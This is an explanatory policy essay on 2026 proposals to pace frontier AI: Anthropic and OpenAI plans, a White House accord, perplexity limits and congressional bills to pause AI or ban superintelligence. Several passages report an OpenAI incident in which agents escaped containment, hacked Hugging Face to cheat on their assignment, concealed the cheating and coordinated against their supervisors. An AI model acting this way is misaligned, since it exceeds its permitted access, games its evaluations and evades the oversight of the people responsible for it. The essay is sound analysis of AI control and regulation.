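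Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many earlier ones had not. Timing is probably part of the answer, because the summer's hacking incidents had given people something concrete to connect it to. Coxon was also hard to dismiss as a salesman. He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and he told Axios (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show that he was right. The number of views is evidence that the warning drew attention, but little evidence of how many viewers agreed with him.

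### What Amodei asked for in September

In June, Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments needed the authority to intervene when a company deployed a dangerous model, which is step 4 on the scale. On September 12, four days after Coxon's post, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay on his own website, and wrote that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

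His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He feared that this, the beginning of recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was the OpenAI incident. It did little damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could, within six to twelve months, take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

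Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
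2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

Amodei rejected a halt, writing that pacing does not mean stopping model training or technical progress. He also thought that a pause had "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so researchers had little to study. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believed that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the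 danger. Devor reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Amodei also favored a "full-on pause" enforced by government. That seems to conflict with his September essay, and in November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

His argument about 2023 is fair to the pause letter's critics but less fair to its signers, who had listed what they would do with the time, including writing shared safety protocols and setting up auditors and a regulator. Lawmakers could have begun that work with the models of 2023, and much of it is still undone.

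Amodei also wrote in the essay that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wanted to protect that lead with tighter controls on chip exports and measures against the distillation of American models. But he hoped to gain a year or two, and he has put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. On his own figures, coordination among democracies would not gain enough time without some agreement with Beijing.

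Some researchers think the constraint is looser than that. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimated that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy from them. If American companies held each model back for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. But Zilan Qian reported in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. A politician who accepts Amodei's condition could therefore keep saying that the lead is too small.

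Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to give evaluators access. Musk's support was more qualified. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release what they had developed. Withholding a new model would protect the public from its misuse, but it wouldn't help if the developer itself couldn't control the model, which was what worried Amodei most.

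### Washington refuses, then accepts a voluntary accord

Republican leaders, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, refused to support a slowdown. Trump used the word "hoax" in his posts, and Vice President JD Vance spoke of a "Trojan horse". Their words suggest that they distrusted the executives' motives as much as they disagreed about the danger. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's main reason, "whoever wins AI wins", to which Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to shut China out of AI governance and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei had paired the plan with stricter chip controls.

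On September 29, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. They agreed that every company developing or deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

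- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and afterward, including whether it breaks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

No layer limits how fast a company may develop new models, and the accord is unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves, which keeps federal policy at step 2, voluntary guidance. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

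Even so, Trump had endorsed ideas he previously kept at a distance. In June he had ruled out any mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. California had dropped outside audits from its safety law in 2025 as too much to ask of companies, and a year later a Republican president was recommending them. Trump still did not accept Amodei's main point, and said at the signing that there would be "a winner and a loser" in the race and probably no second place.

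### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would have examined frontier models, but would not have needed a license. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

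Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A company could have chosen a lenient evaluator, and officials would have had to prove an imminent catastrophe before they knew much about the model. The draft barely reaches step 4, and its part on state laws leans toward step 1. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". The company had opposed the Republican moratorium of 2025 because it offered no national standard in return, so supporting preemption combined with a federal law was not a reversal. But weeks earlier Amodei had told the public that the industry must slow down, and the bill gave officials little power to force this.

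### A speed limit and a ceiling

On November 30 Amodei published a stricter set of proposals, and a few hours later Altman and Brockman published theirs. Both companies wanted people to stay in control of AI, but Anthropic focused on the speed of development and OpenAI on the level AI may reach.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five principles for a federal law. UA.News describes them in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

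- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks before it trained a new model and before it used one internally, as well as before it sold one, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed independent organizations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous.
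- **Embedded evaluators.** The September commitment would become compulsory.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before it used a new model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** The law would also slow the advance of the most capable models as a whole.

Two of these changes, licensing evaluators and letting a regulator block a release, match the objections to the leaked bill. The critics may have persuaded Anthropic, or the company may have wanted a weak bill that could pass and saved its stronger proposals for an essay, which didn't have to. Its next draft should show which explanation is closer to the truth.

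The speed limit is the most original of the five. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei wants each new model to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build its successor, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. People would study the model during that time. He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A 90-day wait would allow at most four cycles a year, and a 60-day wait at most six, however quickly the models work. A company could still use older models for research in the meantime, so the rule would slow the feedback without stopping progress.

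Without a rule of this kind, the cycle could speed up considerably. In September Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and contributed to more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Amodei wrote that no existing model could build its successor without human help but that one might soon, and that any company that tried this would be acting dangerously.

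Anthropic has set itself a shorter wait of 14 days before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can work on future models, with an exception for safety research. That would allow up to 26 cycles a year of models helping to build new ones, while Amodei wants the law to permit four to six. The difference may be because a company that waits alone can lose ground to its competitors, but two weeks is a short time to study a model whose faults may be hard to see.

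Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

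In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the labs would agree on a series of limits and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

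A limit tied to safeguards answers Altman's 2023 question about whether a six-month pause would simply lead to another. Development stops when a model reaches the limit and resumes when the safeguards are ready, so nobody has to guess how long the safeguards will take. If they were never ready, the limit would work like the ban on superintelligence that campaigners proposed in 2025. But OpenAI proposed an agreement among companies, which they could abandon. Amodei thinks only a law would make every company comply, so his plan belongs at step 5, with testing powers from step 4. OpenAI's plan is voluntary for now, so it has the legal force of step 2.

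### How to measure progress

A limit needs a number. Pachocki had suggested one on November 22, in a proposal that Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then

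- Loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a test text
- Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. A limit would bar developers from training a model below a certain perplexity until people can understand and monitor AI's behavior to an agreed standard. Pachocki thought this was urgent because AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

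Governments have so far relied on compute thresholds, as in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through more capable models. Perplexity avoids this problem because it measures the trained model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

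Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's answer on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on it because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Much of a modern model's ability comes from this stage, in which it learns to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

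Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. This is his most serious objection, because a limit on perplexity alone could change how companies make dangerous models without making the models less dangerous. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving the same pretrained model through reinforcement learning without breaking the rule. Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the two scientists may not disagree much, but neither company has yet said what those measurements would be or where to set the first limit.

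### Whether the companies were serving themselves

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Senators raised the possibility when Altman asked for licensing in 2023, and Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised it again in 2026. He argued that Amodei had written pages about how to align AI but nothing about how to align the officials who would control it. He expected the largest labs, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut others out.

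The speed limit is an odd tool for that purpose, because it would bind whichever company is ahead, and its rivals could use the wait to catch up. Testing and licensing fit Le Pogam's argument better, because they raise the same problem for newcomers as the agency Altman proposed in 2023. The measures against China are the most obviously profitable for Anthropic. Cheap Chinese models compete with its own, so it gains if Chinese companies cannot train their models on Claude's outputs or buy the best chips. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation while denying that it ever wanted a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download.

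Some readers also suspected a financial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed in June to sell shares to the public, and these readers treated the September essay as advertising, reasoning that a product powerful enough to endanger the world must be worth a great deal. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale on November 19, according to UA.News. Its costs gave it another possible motive. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that the company had an operating loss and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic could benefit if everyone agreed to spend less on competing. But it also needs fast-growing revenue to pay those bills, and better models bring in revenue, so its finances don't clearly favor slowing down.

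Other critics thought Anthropic was going too fast and using its warnings as a cover. On November 18, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei had signed in 2023, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also noted that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to develop faster, so they shared a distrust of Anthropic but not a view about regulation.

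METR's findings support part of their complaint. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had published his September essay during METR's review. According to Infobae, Anthropic's own figures for one week in July showed that 6 percent of its research computing went to safety. However, METR could reach its conclusion only because Anthropic had invited it in and let it see data on unreleased models. Anthropic also accepted an embarrassing result two weeks before the share sale, though it blacked out much of the report, which makes the findings harder to check.

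The companies' sacrifices are also evidence. The largest is Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next frontier model, which Amodei called "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to alignment and other safety-related projects. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it can better detect misuse. OpenAI paused training after its July incident and published perplexity figures that, as Pachocki admitted, give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

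These measures set Anthropic back, but only to a limited extent. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. The company announced the training delay eleven days after it had collected the money from its share sale, so the news could not lower the price it received, though it could still hurt its shareholders. Anthropic can also change its promises on the 14-day wait and the training delay, as it changed earlier commitments in February.

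Google has so far given up less. Hassabis supported the September essay and Pichai signed the accord, but the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". If Google keeps up that pace, Anthropic will lose ground for having acted first, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

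Self-interest helps explain the measures the companies chose, including their rejection of a pause, the controls on China and the gentle wording of the leaked bill, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Anthropic would give its rivals an extra six weeks or let outsiders report that it was speeding up. Most of the executives also say they are afraid of what they are building and can't slow down alone, which gives them a reason to want rules that bind everyone. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, wondered whether anyone else would do the same. As of December 4, no other leading lab had announced a matching delay.

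## Bills in Congress to pause AI and ban superintelligence

The heads of the leading AI companies wanted slower development in the fall of 2026, but Dario Amodei still ruled out a pause. Some members of Congress went further. On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They wanted to pause work on the most advanced models (step 6 on the scale of positions) and permanently ban superintelligence (step 7), which an online petition had called for less than a year earlier.

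### From petition to bill

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the pause letter, released a one-sentence statement. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". In a preamble, the institute described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

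*Superintelligence ban*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, traces the idea behind the petition to the early 2000s, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving AI could outrun human oversight. The 2025 signers were a much more varied group than the people who had worried about this before. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former top US military officer Mike Mullen and, on the right, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, though all three had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

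Few of the best-known signers held elected office, so by Joseph Lehman's test the statement was weak evidence of what a politician could safely support. But it showed that a ban appealed to people who agreed on little else.

On March 25, 2026, Sanders introduced S. 4214, his first attempt to turn such demands into law. The bill would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would also stop upgrades to existing AI data centers and bar American companies from exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Companies could still train models in the data centers they already had. The bill would therefore limit the growth of computing power, which puts it at step 5, a legally slowed pace.

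Sanders's co-author was Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. In the bill, they quoted the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, petitions with no legal force, as part of the case for a law. They also included a good deal about money and jobs. A House version dated June 4 (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) gives Bill Gates's wealth as $101 billion beside his prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things", and mentions Amazon's plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots.

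*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also quotes AI executives. Elon Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. These quotations only partly support the bill, because it would bind American companies whatever anyone else did.

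Other Democrats were more cautious. In August, possible 2028 presidential candidates were still reluctant to call for a halt. Representative Brad Sherman of California thought catastrophic risks were so neglected that he wrote a research bill with advice from Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet in arguing for the bill on its website, his office wrote that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 never happened, "nor is any future pause likely".

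On September 3 Sanders and Casar announced that they would seek a ban on superintelligence, citing the incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and told one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. Five days after the announcement Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and on September 15 Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British legislators were also considering a ban.

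Presidential hopefuls hurried to publish plans for regulating AI. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced his on September 22, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Ro Khanna, a California Democrat often mentioned as a candidate, called that week for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", well short of a ban. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing came in the same weeks, so the timing doesn't show that the bill prompted these politicians to act.

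### What the ban would cover

A ban needs a definition, and the sponsors changed theirs between the announcement and the bill. The petition and the two versions set the bar at quite different heights:

- **October 2025 petition.** AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.
- **September 3 summary.** AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This is the wording of Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.
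- **September 23 announcement.** AI that exceeds human performance across *most* domains, according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

Under the September 3 wording, a prosecutor could have argued that some models already on sale were illegal, since they match people at a broad range of tasks. The later wording makes that harder to argue, but officials would still have to decide which domains count and whether a model must exceed the average person or the best specialist in each. A model might do the first in most subjects long before it does the second. The petition had avoided both problems by setting a threshold that no existing model came close to meeting.

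Sanders and Casar added a separate definition based on danger, under which a system is also superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, praised this definition because it covers AI that might cause extinction without requiring lawmakers to predict how such a system would work, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. But nobody can safely test whether a system can overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer it from smaller tests and argue with the developer about what the results meant.

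Sanders and Casar also wanted to stop AI well before it met either definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. TRT Haber also lists the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. An adviser who helped write the bill told reporters that the aim was to prevent recursive self-improvement.

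The list of precursors may matter more than the definition of superintelligence, because existing models arguably have some of those precursors. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal what they were doing, and Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research. If a precursor makes a system illegal, as Casar's description suggests, the companies might have to withdraw their best products. But Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. That would leave officials to decide what to do about each model.

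### The pause above 10^25 operations

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk, but crossing it there leads to testing rather than a halt.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each doing 5×10^14 useful operations a second. That is about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022.

- Speed of the cluster = 10,000 × 5×10^14 = 5×10^18 operations a second
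- Time to reach the threshold = 10^25 ÷ (5×10^18) = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

With 100,000 chips, the company would reach the threshold in a little over two days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the 23-day run would cost about $11 million. That is far below the $100 million minimum in SB 1047, so the pause would cover many companies that Scott Wiener had meant to exempt.

It would also have covered models that are years old. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Meta said it used 3.8×10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. Companies seldom publish these figures now, but today's leading models are almost certainly far above the limit. Sanders and Casar would stop companies at about half of GPT-4's training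 computation, a lower limit than the pause letter's.

A low threshold still lets some capable models through. By outside estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 with roughly a third of 10^25 operations, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A company under the pause could assign its best researchers to efficient models just below the threshold, which would partly defeat the pause's purpose.

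Sanders and Casar describe a pause on development, and Casar told reporters that it would not cover all AI systems, so people could presumably keep using their current chatbots. It is less clear whether a company could keep updating a model it had already trained past the bill's threshold. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association and favors business-friendly rules, told reporters that some executives could say they had already crossed that threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

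The pause has no end date. According to Stan, it would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department empty, or end it quickly by hiring people who would write lenient rules. Tying the end to an institution avoids Altman's objection to a fixed six-month pause, but the department could meet both conditions before anyone knows how to control advanced AI.

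### A department, prison terms and a treaty

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would essentially be the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023. The bill would therefore move the most advanced legal models from step 6 to step 4 after the pause, and permanently ban anything more advanced.

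The department would have a cabinet secretary and a board of scientific advisers. Its staff would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that staff could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This would work only if officials could destroy a system that, under one of the bill's definitions, is able to overthrow their government.

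Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders compares to the penalty for unlawfully making nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, these sentences could apply to company decision-makers and to people outside companies who violate the law recklessly. A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit its intellectual property and other assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". California's SB 53, by comparison, caps fines at $1 million per violation. Max thought the penalties were poorly defined and probably unconstitutional. He has a point about the definitions, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and engineers might not know whether their model exceeds humans in "most" domains.

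The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department and the State Department would work together on this effort. The sponsors do not describe the domestic pause as depending on an international agreement.

Some employees of AI companies supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Other people who wanted stronger rules did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the sponsors "deserve credit", but he preferred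 "a more measured approach". Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agreed that Congress had to act quickly, but thought the sponsors had neglected other ways to prevent harm, such as having independent organizations check the companies' safety practices.

### The milder bills

Most of what Congress was considering was closer to Frazier's preference. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams contrasted it with the ban because its guidelines are voluntary. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also fall well short of halting development.

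| | What it would do | Who would decide | Sponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Ban superintelligence; pause models trained with 10^25 operations or more | A new federal department | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | In committee in both chambers |
| Data center moratorium (S. 4214) | Stop the building of data centers | Congress, by passing a safety law | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 |
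| FRONTIER Act | Set national rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and limit state rules | Congress, which would set the national standard | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Sponsors still revising it in November 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Publish guidelines for using AI agents safely | Each organization that uses them | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Introduced September 2026 |

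The bills with sponsors from both parties would restrain developers least, though the AI Kill Switch Act may be an exception. Such bills would write into law a shutdown power like the one Lutnick used in June. That power is a form of step 4 and is much easier to defend than a ban, because an official would use it only against a particular model and only after something had gone wrong.

### The arguments over a halt

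Sanders bases his case largely on the companies' own warnings. He told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, and he compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. A loss of control over superintelligence may be irreversible, unlike an unnecessary pause, which a government can end. But if AI brings the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar hopes for, patients will suffer for every year that a pause delays them.

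Amodei accepts most of this reasoning about danger but disagrees about the remedy. He wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. He and Sanders therefore differ over whether safety research can keep up while companies continue to train new models.

Opponents of a halt most often argue that it would benefit China. Trump, who sees AI as a race with one winner, told the United Nations on September 22 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He meant AI in general, but Casar quoted the remark against him the next day. The objection is serious because the pause would begin immediately, while American diplomats were still seeking an agreement. Casar admitted that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory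 pause at home without one.

Supporters of a halt can point to ChinaTalk's estimates, which suggest that a delay of several months would slow Chinese companies too, since they copy American models. The argument weakens the longer a pause lasts, because Chinese researchers would make their own discoveries. Export controls would help slow them, and both of Sanders's bills rely on such controls, but Chinese companies already have many chips.

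A better reply is that a lead is of little use if nobody can control what the leader builds. The Chinese government has at least as much reason as the American one to fear a system that ignores its orders, which might make an agreement possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and stop research leading toward superintelligence, while people kept their access to today's AI. Since the two governments don't trust each other, each would need to know where the other's AI chips are and what companies are using them for. Scher and colleagues, who are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

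Supporters and opponents of a halt both have good reason to want the means to verify one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy paper by the research organization RAND, which recommends that the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. Its recommendations include learning to track computing power at home and abroad, and developing technology to check that countries keep their agreements. A pause that began only when China accepted a matching one would answer most of the objection to a halt, but it would let Beijing decide whether the United States ever paused.

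The worry about backlash comes from people who are concerned about AI. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has warned safety advocates against trying to build a mass movement. He fears it would take on other complaints about technology and turn AI safety into a partisan fight, making careful rules harder to pass. Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument about the campaign to abolish the police.

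The data center bill shows how a backlash could happen. A Republican senator who feared human extinction would have to support a text that also lists billionaires' fortunes, and neither of Sanders's bills had a Republican author. On the other hand, Bannon signed the petition for a ban and, as Axios notes, he and Sanders have both campaigned against data centers. There was also little sign of a backlash by early December. Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, Trump signed an accord that recommended outside audits, and Gottheimer and Lawler's milder bill has support from both parties. But a backlash would be most likely if the ban had a real chance of passing, and so far it has had none.

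Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the reasoning behind a ban. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to adopt new technology. They expect familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and better computer security to control most of the risk. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands and would rather make society resilient, because such restrictions concentrate power and leave society less able to cope when they fail.

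The Hugging Face attack counts against this view, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone having to adopt them first. Slow adoption offers little protection against a model that acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the attack did limited damage and that better security is the obvious remedy. Someone who accepts their view could also have no strong objection to banning superintelligence, since a law against something that will not exist for decades would do little harm. Their argument is a much stronger objection to the pause, which would stop ordinary models now and delay benefits that they think the country could have safely.

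### Chances in the new Congress

Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress in November, which they did. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called in a post for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence, Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. When Amodei published his proposals for a federal law on November 30, Casar replied the same night, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

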